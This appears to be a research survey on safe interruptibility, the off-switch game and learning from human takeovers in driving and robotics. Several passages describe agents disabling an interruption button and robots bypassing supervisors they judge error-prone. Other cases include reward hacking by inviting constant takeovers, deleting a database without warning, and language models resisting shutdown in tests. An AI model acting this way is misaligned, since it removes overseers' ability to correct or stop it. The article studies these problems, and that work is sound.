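The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa require a finite number of states, a way to get from any state to any other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A street does not meet these conditions, because a robot that has killed a cyclist cannot return to a state in which the cyclist is alive. Another proof covers a much more capable, idealised agent that comes to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With small modifications, this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker, averaged sense.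 Nobody could build it, because its calculations are uncomputable, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown.

A more practical limitation is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the designers have written a correct reward function, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption. If the delivery robot at the kerb were safely interruptible but its collision penalty were still too small, it would keep choosing to cross even after a thousand stops. It would never learn to get round its supervisor, which helps keep it safe under supervision, but it would be no safer once the supervisor left. The penalty for blocked actions in the Atari experiments was meant to help the agent learn from each override. That is reasonable when the agent cannot disable the override, but much riskier for a robot that can reach the switch.

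### Tests in a small warehouse

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small grid to test for this problem. An agent has to walk through a narrow corridor to a goal. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends, and a button off the main path disables that tile. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, counts 8 steps for the direct route and 12 for the route via the button, so they score 42 and 38 if the agent isn't frozen. A frozen agent keeps losing points until the 100-step limit and ends with −100. The direct route therefore averages 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100, or −29, so an agent that maximises reward will take the route via the button.

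The agent never sees its safety score, which counts only the episodes without an interruption. The direct route scores higher, 42 to 38. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and fails if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

Leike and colleagues ran two learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on the whole suite of grids. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores wherever these differed from the visible reward. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither agent has any mechanism for the problem. Rainbow is derived from Q-learning, but this doesn't protect it here because the tile holds the agent in place whatever action it chooses (the bottom row of the table above).

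Nine years later, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of the same grids, with the limit cut to 50 steps. The prompt showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards. The last three rows below show what fixed strategies would score under these rules, rather than test results.

| | Average reward | Average safety score |
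|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |
| Always takes the direct route | −4 | 42 |
| Always presses the button | 38 | 38 |
| Never reaches the goal | −50 | −50 |

Çağatan and Zhao read Qwen3-235B-Thinking's reasoning and found that it got its nearly perfect safety score by accident. The model mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked onto it, and concluded after the shutdown that the object "must have been picked up". The low scores are just as hard to interpret, because a model that reliably disabled the interruption would have averaged 38 points of reward, and none came close. The two GPT models seem mostly to have failed to find the goal. The test therefore provides very little evidence about whether any of the four models would avoid a shutdown that it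 understood.

### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible agent is indifferent to the button. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for conditions under which an agent has a positive reason to leave the button working. Their robot aims to do what is good for a particular person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, which bypasses the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means telling the person its plan and waiting for them to allow it or press the button. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts this as a game in which chance moves first and sets how much the action is worth, and only the person sees the result.

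Suppose the action is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3, which is 0, the same as switching off. A faultless person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0, or 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. With $U$ for the worth of the action and $\pi^H(U)$ for the probability that the person allows it, the incentive to defer is

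$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

If the person is rational, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

In the off-switch game, the robot has an incentive to wait for the human only because a press of the switch carries information about the value of its action. If the switch were triggered at random, regardless of that value, the robot would gain nothing by waiting. Orseau and Armstrong deliberately keep the agent from treating a press as information about its task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the two results complementary. Their result concerns which policy is best, while Orseau and Armstrong's concerns whether interruptions disturb the learning of that policy.

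### A person who makes mistakes

Real supervisors press the switch at the wrong moment and miss the right one. If the person errs at rate $e$ in both directions, deferring is worth

$$0.6 \times 2(1-e) - 0.4 \times 3e = 1.2(1 - 2e)$$

At an error rate of 10% that is 0.96, and at 50% it is 0. So it might seem that the robot should defer to anybody who does better than a coin toss. But that depends on acting and switching off being equally good, which makes the robot as undecided as it can be. As it grows more confident, it tolerates far fewer mistakes:

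| Robot's probability that the action is good | Worth of acting | Worth of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | never pays |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, and argue that it is sometimes right. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also use a kinder model of human error, in which people mostly slip when little is at stake:

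$$\pi^H(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

In this formula $e$ is the usual mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how unreliable the person is. With $\beta$ at 1, the person wrongly stops the good action about 12% of the time and lets the bad one through about 5% of the time, and deferring is worth 1.0. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive

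$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what overruling would cost if it were as random as lightning. The other term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the real stakes.

Letting a robot bypass a supervisor it considers more likely to err than itself makes sense when the supervisor is a toddler, but it is less reassuring when the supervisor is an adult, because the robot itself estimates the supervisor's error rate. A robot that is 90% sure it is right and estimates that rate at 20% will bypass a supervisor who actually errs only 5% of the time.

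### A robot with the wrong prior

The robot's prior, the probabilities it starts with, can also be wrong. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 0.6, but the designers have given the robot a prior of 0.99. The robot will bypass a supervisor who errs 10% of the time, because it calculates that acting is worth 1.95 and deferring about 1.78. With the true probability, acting gives the person 0 on average, while deferring would give 0.96. If the prior gives a bad outcome zero probability, the robot will treat every press as a mistake, however many there are.

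Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and making it more deferential than that reduced its usefulness more as its number of options grew. They left the effects of a misspecified model to future work. This reply is rather weak. People want an off switch largely because they may have misspecified the robot's values, and here the switch works only if they have specified its uncertainty about those values well.

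Even with an accurate prior, uncertainty makes a robot defer only while the person knows something that it can't learn more easily in another way. In the example, a robot that could find out for itself whether the action was worth +2 or −3 would earn 1.2 without asking anyone, compared with 0.96 for deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an entry on this "problem of fully updated deference" from Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment.

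### Language-model agents

The distinction between replaced actions and events in the environment applies quite directly to language-model agents, but the proofs do not. Developers usually train these models with policy-gradient methods, which make a model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring runs. Leike and colleagues list policy gradients among the on-policy methods that are not safely interruptible without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all such methods could be easily fixed.

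Suppose a coding agent announces that it is about to delete a database, the user stops it, and the company later trains on the run with a score of zero because the task was unfinished. In another run, the agent deletes the database without warning and gets full marks. Training on both runs would favour deleting without warning, just as Sarsa favoured the detour. An agent with fixed weights can't learn this way during use, but if it writes rules to an external memory, it could still record that announcing a deletion leads to a stop. Language models are also trained on a lot of text about shutdown before anyone interrupts them, and they can infer from a task description that a stopped agent will not finish. Neither route depends on an update rule that Orseau and Armstrong analysed.

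The off-switch game is harder to apply to language models, because they have no explicit probability distribution over their users' values that a designer could widen. *The Oversight Game* (2025) fits them better. At each step, an agent either acts on its own or asks for oversight, and the 2016 off-switch game is a special case with a single decision. The agent's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned from, so designers can shape that incentive without giving the agent a prior over human values, though they still have to get the rewards right.

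Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests, and Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct would require its models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Microsoft plans to use the code in training after a public consultation. Whether its models accepted shutdown would then depend on how well they had learned the rule, and testers would have to check this in situations the training did not cover.

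## Drivers who take over from a learning agent

A driver who takes the wheel from a learning car both overrides and corrects it. Suppose the car drifts towards a parked van for three seconds before the driver grabs the wheel and steers around it. The software can train the car to copy the steering, to avoid the drift, or both, and this choice affects how the car later drives on its own.

### Why the driver needs full control

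The simplest way to learn from drivers is behavioural cloning, which records a person driving and trains a network to choose the same actions in the same situations. Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small error takes the car into a situation missing from the recordings, where it makes a larger error. An algorithm called DAgger addresses this by choosing at random, with weighted odds, whether the car carries out the person's action or the learner's. The car then reaches the positions its own errors lead to, while the person supplies the right action at every step.

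*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that DAgger's random switching of control between the person and the agent makes the person's corrections worse. People steer by turning the wheel, watching how the car responds and adjusting. If many of their commands never reach the car, the steering seems to lag, and they may turn harder to compensate. Pilots who overcorrect like this can make an aircraft oscillate. DAgger then records the driver's exaggerated steering as the right action. In the paper's DAgger comparison runs, the person's share of control fell from 85% of steps to about 44% by the fifth round of training.

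HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, replaces the coin toss with the person's own judgement. The learner drives until the person thinks it has left the set of safe states, $\mathcal{P}$. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The policy that drives the car in round $i$ is

$$\pi_i(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \bigl(1 - g(x_t)\bigr)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the person and $\pi_{N_i}$ the learner. The gate $g$ is 1 outside $\mathcal{P}$ and 0 inside it. The person sees the full state $x_t$, while the learner gets only a narrower observation $o_t$. The software saves the person's actions during takeovers, adds them to the earlier recordings and retrains the learner after each round.

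### Measuring the learner's doubt

Takeovers also reveal which situations the learner handles badly. Kelly and colleagues use a group of neural networks as the learner, and measure how much their outputs disagree. If $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of those outputs, the learner's doubt is

$$d_N(o_t) = \lVert \operatorname{diag}(C_t) \rVert_2$$

The networks output a steering angle and a speed. If the variances of these outputs are 0.3 and 0.4, for example, the doubt is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2}$, or 0.5. The software logs the doubt at the moment of each takeover, and the threshold $\tau$ is the average of the last quarter of the log, so after 40 takeovers it would be the average of the last ten entries. Kelly and colleagues use only the latest takeovers because the learner is most like the finished one by then.

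In simulation, the car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. The researchers started the finished policy from similar positions where its doubt was either below or above the threshold $\tau$. When it started below $\tau$, it had 0.6 collisions and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre. When it started above $\tau$, it had 7.5 collisions and left the road 12.1 times per kilometre. The threshold therefore separates safer situations from more dangerous ones, and Kelly and colleagues suggest using it to hand control to a more cautious system. But because $\tau$ is an average, some of the takeovers used to calculate it happened at lower levels of doubt, and a system that relied on $\tau$ alone would have missed them.

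In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the person's share of control fell. This instability is consistent with the explanation about lag but doesn't prove it.

The researchers then used a real car with simulated obstacles. One person trained it with a separate steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver watched from the car. The finished policies produced these results:

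| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The reported rates imply that the first two policies each drove about a kilometre. A car that averages one collision per kilometre would still drive a kilometre without a collision about 37% of the time, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be luck. Kelly and colleagues caution that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance of the road results. They also warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever the person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

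### Rating both actions

HG-DAgger discards the learner's own driving, including the action that made the person take over. Proxy Value Propagation, the method of Peng and colleagues, uses both. When the person takes over in state $s$, the software records the person's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the agent would have taken. It then trains the value network $Q$ to give $a_h$ a value of +1 and $a_n$ a value of −1:

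$$J^{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|Q(s,a_h) - 1|^2 + |Q(s,a_n) + 1|^2\,\bigr]$$

These are proxy values because no reward lies behind them. A second term spreads them to other states by temporal-difference learning, here the Q-learning update without a reward:

$$J^{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\bigr|^2$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps training stable. The total loss is the sum of the first term, which uses only takeovers, and the second, which uses all the driving. Each training batch takes half its examples from takeovers, because otherwise these become too rare as the agent improves. The car sometimes forgot how to pull away at the start of a trip, for example, although the person had shown it several times. Without the second term, which spreads the values, the car reached its destination in 22% of test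 trips, compared with 86% for the full method.

A more obvious approach would be to reward the person's actions with +1 and penalise the agent's with −1. The penalty can't be applied in the usual way, because the update requires the state an action leads to and the agent's action never took effect. Peng and colleagues tried the +1 alone and found that the agent learned nothing useful, however much the person helped. Instead, it learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would always take over. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, an endless takeover is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, while perfect driving without help is worth 0.

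Proxy values avoid this by comparing two actions in the same state, so the agent can choose the +1 action itself. But they do little to discourage the drift that made the takeover necessary. The drift leads to a state where the best action, steering around the van, is worth 1, so the formula gives the drift a value of 0.99. The driving experiments used TD3, an algorithm that replaces the exact maximum with the value of the action its policy currently selects. The −1 can spread back to earlier actions while the policy still selects the wrong action, but this stops once the agent has learned to swerve.

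### Crashes in training and crashes alone

Peng and colleagues tested their method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic and obstacles. They compared it with ordinary TD3, which learned from a reward without human help, and with several methods that use takeovers. One of these, intervention-weighted regression, imitates the driving data and gives extra weight to takeovers. Another, HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), is an earlier method by some of the same researchers. It learns proxy values, as the new method does, but doesn't limit their size or balance its training batches.

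The simulator counts one crash for every time step in which the car is touching something, so a long scrape counts as several crashes. The crash rates per 1,000 steps below are calculated from the published totals.

| Method | Training steps | Driven by a person | Crash count in training | Per 1,000 steps | Test trips completed | Crash count per test trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 0% | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% | 0.47 |
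| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 76% | 56 | 1.1 | 5% | 1.98 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 45,000 | 79% | 52 | 1.2 | 47% | 1.46 |
| HACO | 40,000 | 48% | 130 | 3.3 | 14% | 1.65 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 40,000 | 37% | 77 | 1.9 | 86% | 0.90 |
| Person driving alone | 30,000 | 100% | 39 | 1.3 | 97% | 0.39 |

Proxy Value Propagation had a crash count of 77 in training, compared with 1,740 for TD3. If the crashes were real, producing a working policy would do far less harm. Human involvement reduced the count mainly by shortening the training, since TD3 drove 25 times as far and had a slightly lower average crash rate per step. At ten steps per second, Proxy Value Propagation's 40,000 training steps last about 67 minutes, so the car was touching something for more than one step per minute even with a person ready to take over.

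The averages don't show that human supervision failed to improve safety, because TD3's average covers its whole run, including the later part, when it had presumably learned to drive better. A fairer comparison would use TD3's first 40,000 steps, or a beginner with the same ability and no supervisor, but the table has neither. The low rates for HG-DAgger and intervention-weighted regression are also easy to misread, because a person drove more than three quarters of the time.

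Driving alone after training, the car trained with proxy values completed more trips than the TD3 car but had nearly twice the crash count per trip. Longer trips could explain some of this difference, since a car that gets further meets more traffic. They probably don't explain most of it, because the car's return, which mainly reflects distance travelled, was only 11% higher. TD3's reward included a penalty for crashing, while the proxy-value car learned only from the person. That person had a crash count of 0.39 per trip when driving alone, less than half that of the car that learned from them. The method is very good at teaching a car to reach its destination quickly, but the results do not show that the finished car is safer than one trained without people.

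The exact numbers also warrant caution. Peng and colleagues tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best, which tends to inflate the results. They repeated the TD3 runs five times but did fewer repetitions with people. Five students took part in total.

A comparison of control devices shows how far safety in training and safety alone can diverge. All three cars learned by Proxy Value Propagation:

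| Control device | Driven by a person | Crash count in training | Test trips completed | Crash count per test trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 26% | 12 | 81% | 1.54 |
| Gamepad | 19% | 21 | 92% | 1.31 |
| Keyboard | 37% | 76 | 86% | 0.90 |

Training was safest when people took over with a steering wheel, but the resulting car was the most dangerous, and the keyboard had the opposite effect. Perhaps people using the wheel kept the car out of trouble so well that it never learned to handle dangerous situations. Three results are too few to establish this explanation, but they are enough to show that we can't judge the trained car's safety by the number of crashes during training.

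The method's safety guarantee covers only the training period. Peng and colleagues prove that the expected discounted number of unwanted actions is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}(\kappa + \epsilon\psi)$$

where $\kappa$ is the rate at which the person lets an unwanted action through, $\epsilon$ is the person's own error rate and $\psi$ is the intervention rate. If the person never missed anything and never drove badly, there would be no unwanted actions in training, even with a terrible agent. The bound says nothing about what that agent would do once the person had left.

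### A penalty for each takeover

The methods so far assume that the person drives well after taking over. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) points out that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it perfectly. Its example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied this would learn to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

RLIF, or reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, learns from the driver's decision to intervene. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Reinforcement learning then passes part of the penalty back to earlier actions. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and ten steps per second, an action that makes a takeover inevitable three seconds later has a value of about −0.74. RLIF therefore treats the drift towards the van as a mistake, whereas proxy values hardly discourage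 it.

RLIF is designed to give the agent an incentive to avoid interruptions, the same incentive that Orseau and Armstrong wanted to remove. The reward also depends entirely on what the supervisor notices. If the car hits a cyclist before the driver reacts, there is no takeover, so the reward is 0. That is higher than the −1 the agent receives for a slow drift that the driver corrects in time.

The method therefore needs a supervisor whose takeovers track the agent's mistakes. In the simulations, the supervisor intervenes with probability $\beta$, usually about 0.95, when

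$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a_h) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a_n) + \delta$$

and with probability $1 - \beta$ otherwise. Here $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the supervisor's judgement of how good each action is, and $\delta$ is how much worse the agent's action must be before the supervisor steps in. The supervisor's judgement can be much better than their own driving, just as a passenger may recognise bad parking without being able to park.

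This separation explains RLIF's most impressive results. In a simulated hopping task, one supervisor judged hopping well but scored only about 15% as much as a good policy. With this supervisor, RLIF reached 108% of the good policy's score, while HG-DAgger reached 25%. RLIF's performance fell when Luo and colleagues made the judgement less accurate. On a task with a robot hand and a pen, its average score was 78 with informed interventions and 35 with random ones, compared with 54 for HG-DAgger.

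Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a robot arm, with a real person intervening. The arm learned to insert a peg in about 20 minutes, with a 100% success rate, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. These results suggest that real interventions can provide enough information to learn such tasks. They don't show how safe the learning is, and Luo and colleagues leave the safety of this kind of exploration to future work.

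### Avoiding the driver by avoiding the task

An agent can avoid takeovers by not doing its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) reports this behaviour in a simulated lunar lander. A supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid every intervention by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

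RLIF gives the same total reward, 0, to every policy that avoids takeovers. If the supervisor takes over whenever the agent departs from the best action, only the best policy gets 0. But many policies, including useless ones, get 0 if the supervisor takes over only when a crash is imminent. The more the supervisor reserves takeovers for real danger, the less the agent can learn from them about the task.

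Pronovost and colleagues deal with this by starting from a prior policy $\pi_0$, for example one that has learned from demonstrations. Their method, RIFT, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term, $\phi$, is the probability of an intervention. The second, weighted by $\omega$, measures how far the new policy $\pi$ departs from the prior. The agent changes the behavior that causes interventions and otherwise acts much as before, so a lander that already tries to land will keep trying.

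RIFT consistently outperformed RLIF on the lander and on two simulated walking and running tasks, especially when interventions provided little information. It also handled delayed interventions better. But it needs a prior policy that contains useful information about the task. Given one that had learned only to avoid interventions and had a success rate of nearly 50%, RIFT made no meaningful improvement. All the supervisors were programs, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people.

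### Learning to act before the takeover

Even an informative takeover may come too late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that veers off its path until a person saves it from hitting a tree. If the robot copies the rescue, it learns to avoid trees but may keep veering off the path. In the paper's driving simulations, some human supervisors waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash.

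One remedy is to penalise several steps before the takeover. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for robot hands, subtracts $\lambda\rho^i$ from the reward $i$ steps before the last autonomous one, where $\rho$ is at most 1. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\rho$ at 0.5, the penalties going backwards would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The penalties shrink because it is less certain that earlier steps caused the takeover, but this is a crude guess, since a good manoeuvre just before a needless takeover gets the largest penalty.

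Rewarding an agent for the final outcome can also assign credit wrongly. If the car completes its trip after the driver has steered it around the van, rewarding the whole trip would reward the drift. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) therefore gives credit for the outcome only to the agent's steps after the last takeover. It concerns robot models that turn images and instructions into actions. The robot still imitates the person's correction, but gets no credit for the correction's success.

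Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor afterwards roughly how much error they tolerated before stepping in. Suppose a distracted driver takes over only after more than 10 units of accumulated error, and an attentive one after more than 3. If the distracted driver takes over in one stretch and the attentive driver doesn't in another, the first stretch must have contained more error. If only the attentive driver takes over, the comparison is inconclusive, because that driver's stretch might contain 4 units of error and the distracted driver's 9. The software uses the clear comparisons to learn a cost for each action, and trains the policy to keep that cost low even in situations where no person showed it what to do. In simulation, this reduced crashes without lowering performance, but it requires people to judge reasonably well how late they stepped in.

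*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that shows drivers where the car will be over the next second if the agent keeps repeating its current action, so that they can take over earlier. When a driver takes over, the system assumes that the driver's action would also be better than the agent's in the next few predicted states, so the agent learns from dangerous positions that the car never entered.

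With real people supervising in MetaDrive, this method completed 76% of test trips after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for Proxy Value Propagation. It also needed fewer human-controlled steps (2,900 against 4,900). Most of the benefit seems to come from training on predicted states. When a program acted as the supervisor, removing that training cut success from 81% to 42%. The method worked best when it extended each correction over four steps, or 0.4 seconds. Over longer periods, the person's action no longer suited the predicted situation. The comparison with real people covers the finished policies' success, return and distance completed but omits crashes, so it doesn't show whether the more successful policies were also safer.

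### Takeovers from cars on the road

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ideas to 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each takeover produced a one-minute recording, which the researchers later used to train an updated driving model. The model in the cars did not learn on the road. In the raw logs, navigation accounted for 35.8% of takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Many of these drivers were therefore correcting the route or driving style, not preventing a crash.

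The researchers shifted each driver's correction earlier by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. This could produce a sensible early swerve or send the car off the road, because a turn that suits one place may not suit the road 20 metres before it. They therefore added 128 alternatives based on the existing model's plans, and trained a second network to score them all. A new path replaced the recorded one only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scored better by a clear margin. This happened for about a third of those moments.

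The test used 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original model passed 70.9% of them. Copying the drivers directly raised this to 75.3%, and the full method raised it to 81.6%, with 108 failures compared with the original model's 171. When other cars cut in, direct copying lowered the pass rate slightly, from 86.9% to 84.9%, while the full method raised it to 92.7%. The drop under direct copying supports the concern that a model can learn the wrong behavior from late or unnecessary takeovers.

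Moving the corrections earlier was not enough alone. In a separate comparison on almost the same scenes, a version that shifted the corrections but omitted the random variations of the model's plans passed only 73.2% of them. Selecting a suitable path seems to matter as much as correcting earlier. In one scene, the original model braked too weakly for a pedestrian and hit them, while the updated model braked earlier and harder and stopped in time.

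These results measure safety after supervision, but only in a simulation where other vehicles followed recorded paths regardless of what the car did. A real driver behind the car might or might not brake when it does, so a model that stops earlier for pedestrians could be hit from behind more often on the road without failing more of these tests.

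## Robots corrected while they work

A robot arm that packs coffee pods moves slowly enough for a person to take over in time, and its mistakes are usually no worse than a dropped pod. Researchers can therefore put it to work, correct it and retrain it on real hardware, which would be too dangerous with a car learning to drive in traffic. The systems they have built differ mainly in which parts of the recorded data the robot learns from.

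### Which steps the robot copies

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe Sirius, a system in which a robot arm does a task while a supervisor watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets into trouble. The joint policy of person and robot has the same form as in HG-DAgger:

$$\pi_{\text{team}} = g\,\pi_H + (1 - g)\,\pi_R$$

The gate $g$ is 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. The person's policy is $\pi_H$ and the robot's is $\pi_R$. Liu and colleagues want to improve $\pi_R$ and lower the intervention rate, which is the average of $g$.

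The robot first learns from 30 to 80 demonstrations. It then works under supervision, and after each round the software retrains it on everything recorded so far. The training is behavioural cloning with a weight on every step. Sirius sorts the steps into four classes and gives each step in class $c$ the weight

$$w = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's share of the record and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have in training. With invented shares for the record, the weights come out like this:

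| Class of step | Share of the record | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Robot acting alone | 55% | 20% | 0.36 |
| Person's actions during takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot's last 15 actions before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |

Takeovers always make up half of the training, because they show how to get out of situations that the robot handles badly. The 15 actions before each takeover are left out. Liu and colleagues reason that the robot usually behaves sensibly on its own, so a takeover suggests that it has just made a mistake. They chose 15 because the robot performs roughly that many actions in the two seconds or so that their supervisor took to react. With a slower supervisor, some of the mistakes would stay in the training data.

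Giving the robot's actions before a takeover a weight of 0 is milder than penalizing them, as RLIF does. The robot isn't trained to repeat those actions, but it doesn't learn to avoid them either. However, a robot that only imitates isn't trained to maximize a reward, so it has no incentive to avoid the supervisor or to seek help.

The researchers ran three rounds on two simulated tasks and two real ones (inserting gears and packing coffee pods). With the supervisor's help, the robot always completed the task. Working alone, it improved over the rounds and ended with the highest success rate on all four tasks, ahead of the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real hardware. For each method, the hardware results come from one training run and 32 trials of the saved version that had done best in a short preliminary test.

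The single person supervising each task also controlled a smaller share of steps with each round, but still had to watch constantly.

When Liu and colleagues limited the record to 500 runs, they got the best results by deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers. On the simulated nut-assembly task this kept about 15% of the data, yet the policy performed at least as well as one trained on everything and learned twice as fast. The robot seems to learn very little from uneventful runs. Saunders and colleagues similarly had trouble finding useful examples once their Pong agent behaved well.

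### Credit for a rescued run

Liu and colleagues also tried a reinforcement learning method on the Sirius data, and it did poorly. Every recorded run ended in success because a person made sure of it, so the final reward carried almost no information about which of the robot's actions were mistakes.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that lets the robot fail and gives a reward only when an image classifier detects that the task is complete. The software keeps one store of demonstrations and another of experience from training, and draws half of each training batch from each store. Human corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own actions go only into the second, so corrections appear more often in training.

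Luo and colleagues warn supervisors against repeatedly taking over for long stretches until the task succeeds, because the robot then overestimates the value of the situations it was in. They found that the robot improved faster when the supervisor made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

HIL-SERL reached 100% success on every task tested, including inserting memory cards and assembling a car dashboard. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation learning with the same amount of human data averaged about 50% success. For one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, HIL-SERL used only demonstrations because correcting the robot in real time was impractical. During tasks that involved contact, a low-level controller also limited the arm's commands for safety, whether or not the supervisor was paying attention.

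### The advantage label

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained *π*0.6*, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their method, RECAP, uses demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own successes and failures.

People mark each run as a success or a failure, and the software turns this into a reward:

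$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful run} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed run} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. A second network, the value function $V$, predicts from the images $o_t$ how much reward is still to come. In a run that is heading for success, this is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action then measures whether the robot got ahead of schedule or fell behind over the next $N$ steps:

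$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Amin and colleagues set $N$ to 50 steps, or about one second. Suppose $V$ predicts that 1,000 steps remain. If one second later it predicts 900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50. If the robot fumbles and $V$ instead predicts 1,100, the advantage is −50 − 1,100 + 1,000 = −150.

Actions above a threshold are labelled "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's recent experience counts as positive. The policy trains on both positive and negative actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the positive label, which steers the policy towards the kind of action that made faster progress than expected. RECAP therefore still learns from bad actions, whereas Sirius ignores those that come before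 a takeover.

Corrections always get the positive label, whatever $V$ predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct the robot well. The robot's actions before the takeover get their labels as usual, so rescued runs could again be a problem. If a supervisor nearly always catches a cup that the robot is about to drop, $V$ will learn that such moments usually end well and rate them too highly for a robot working alone.

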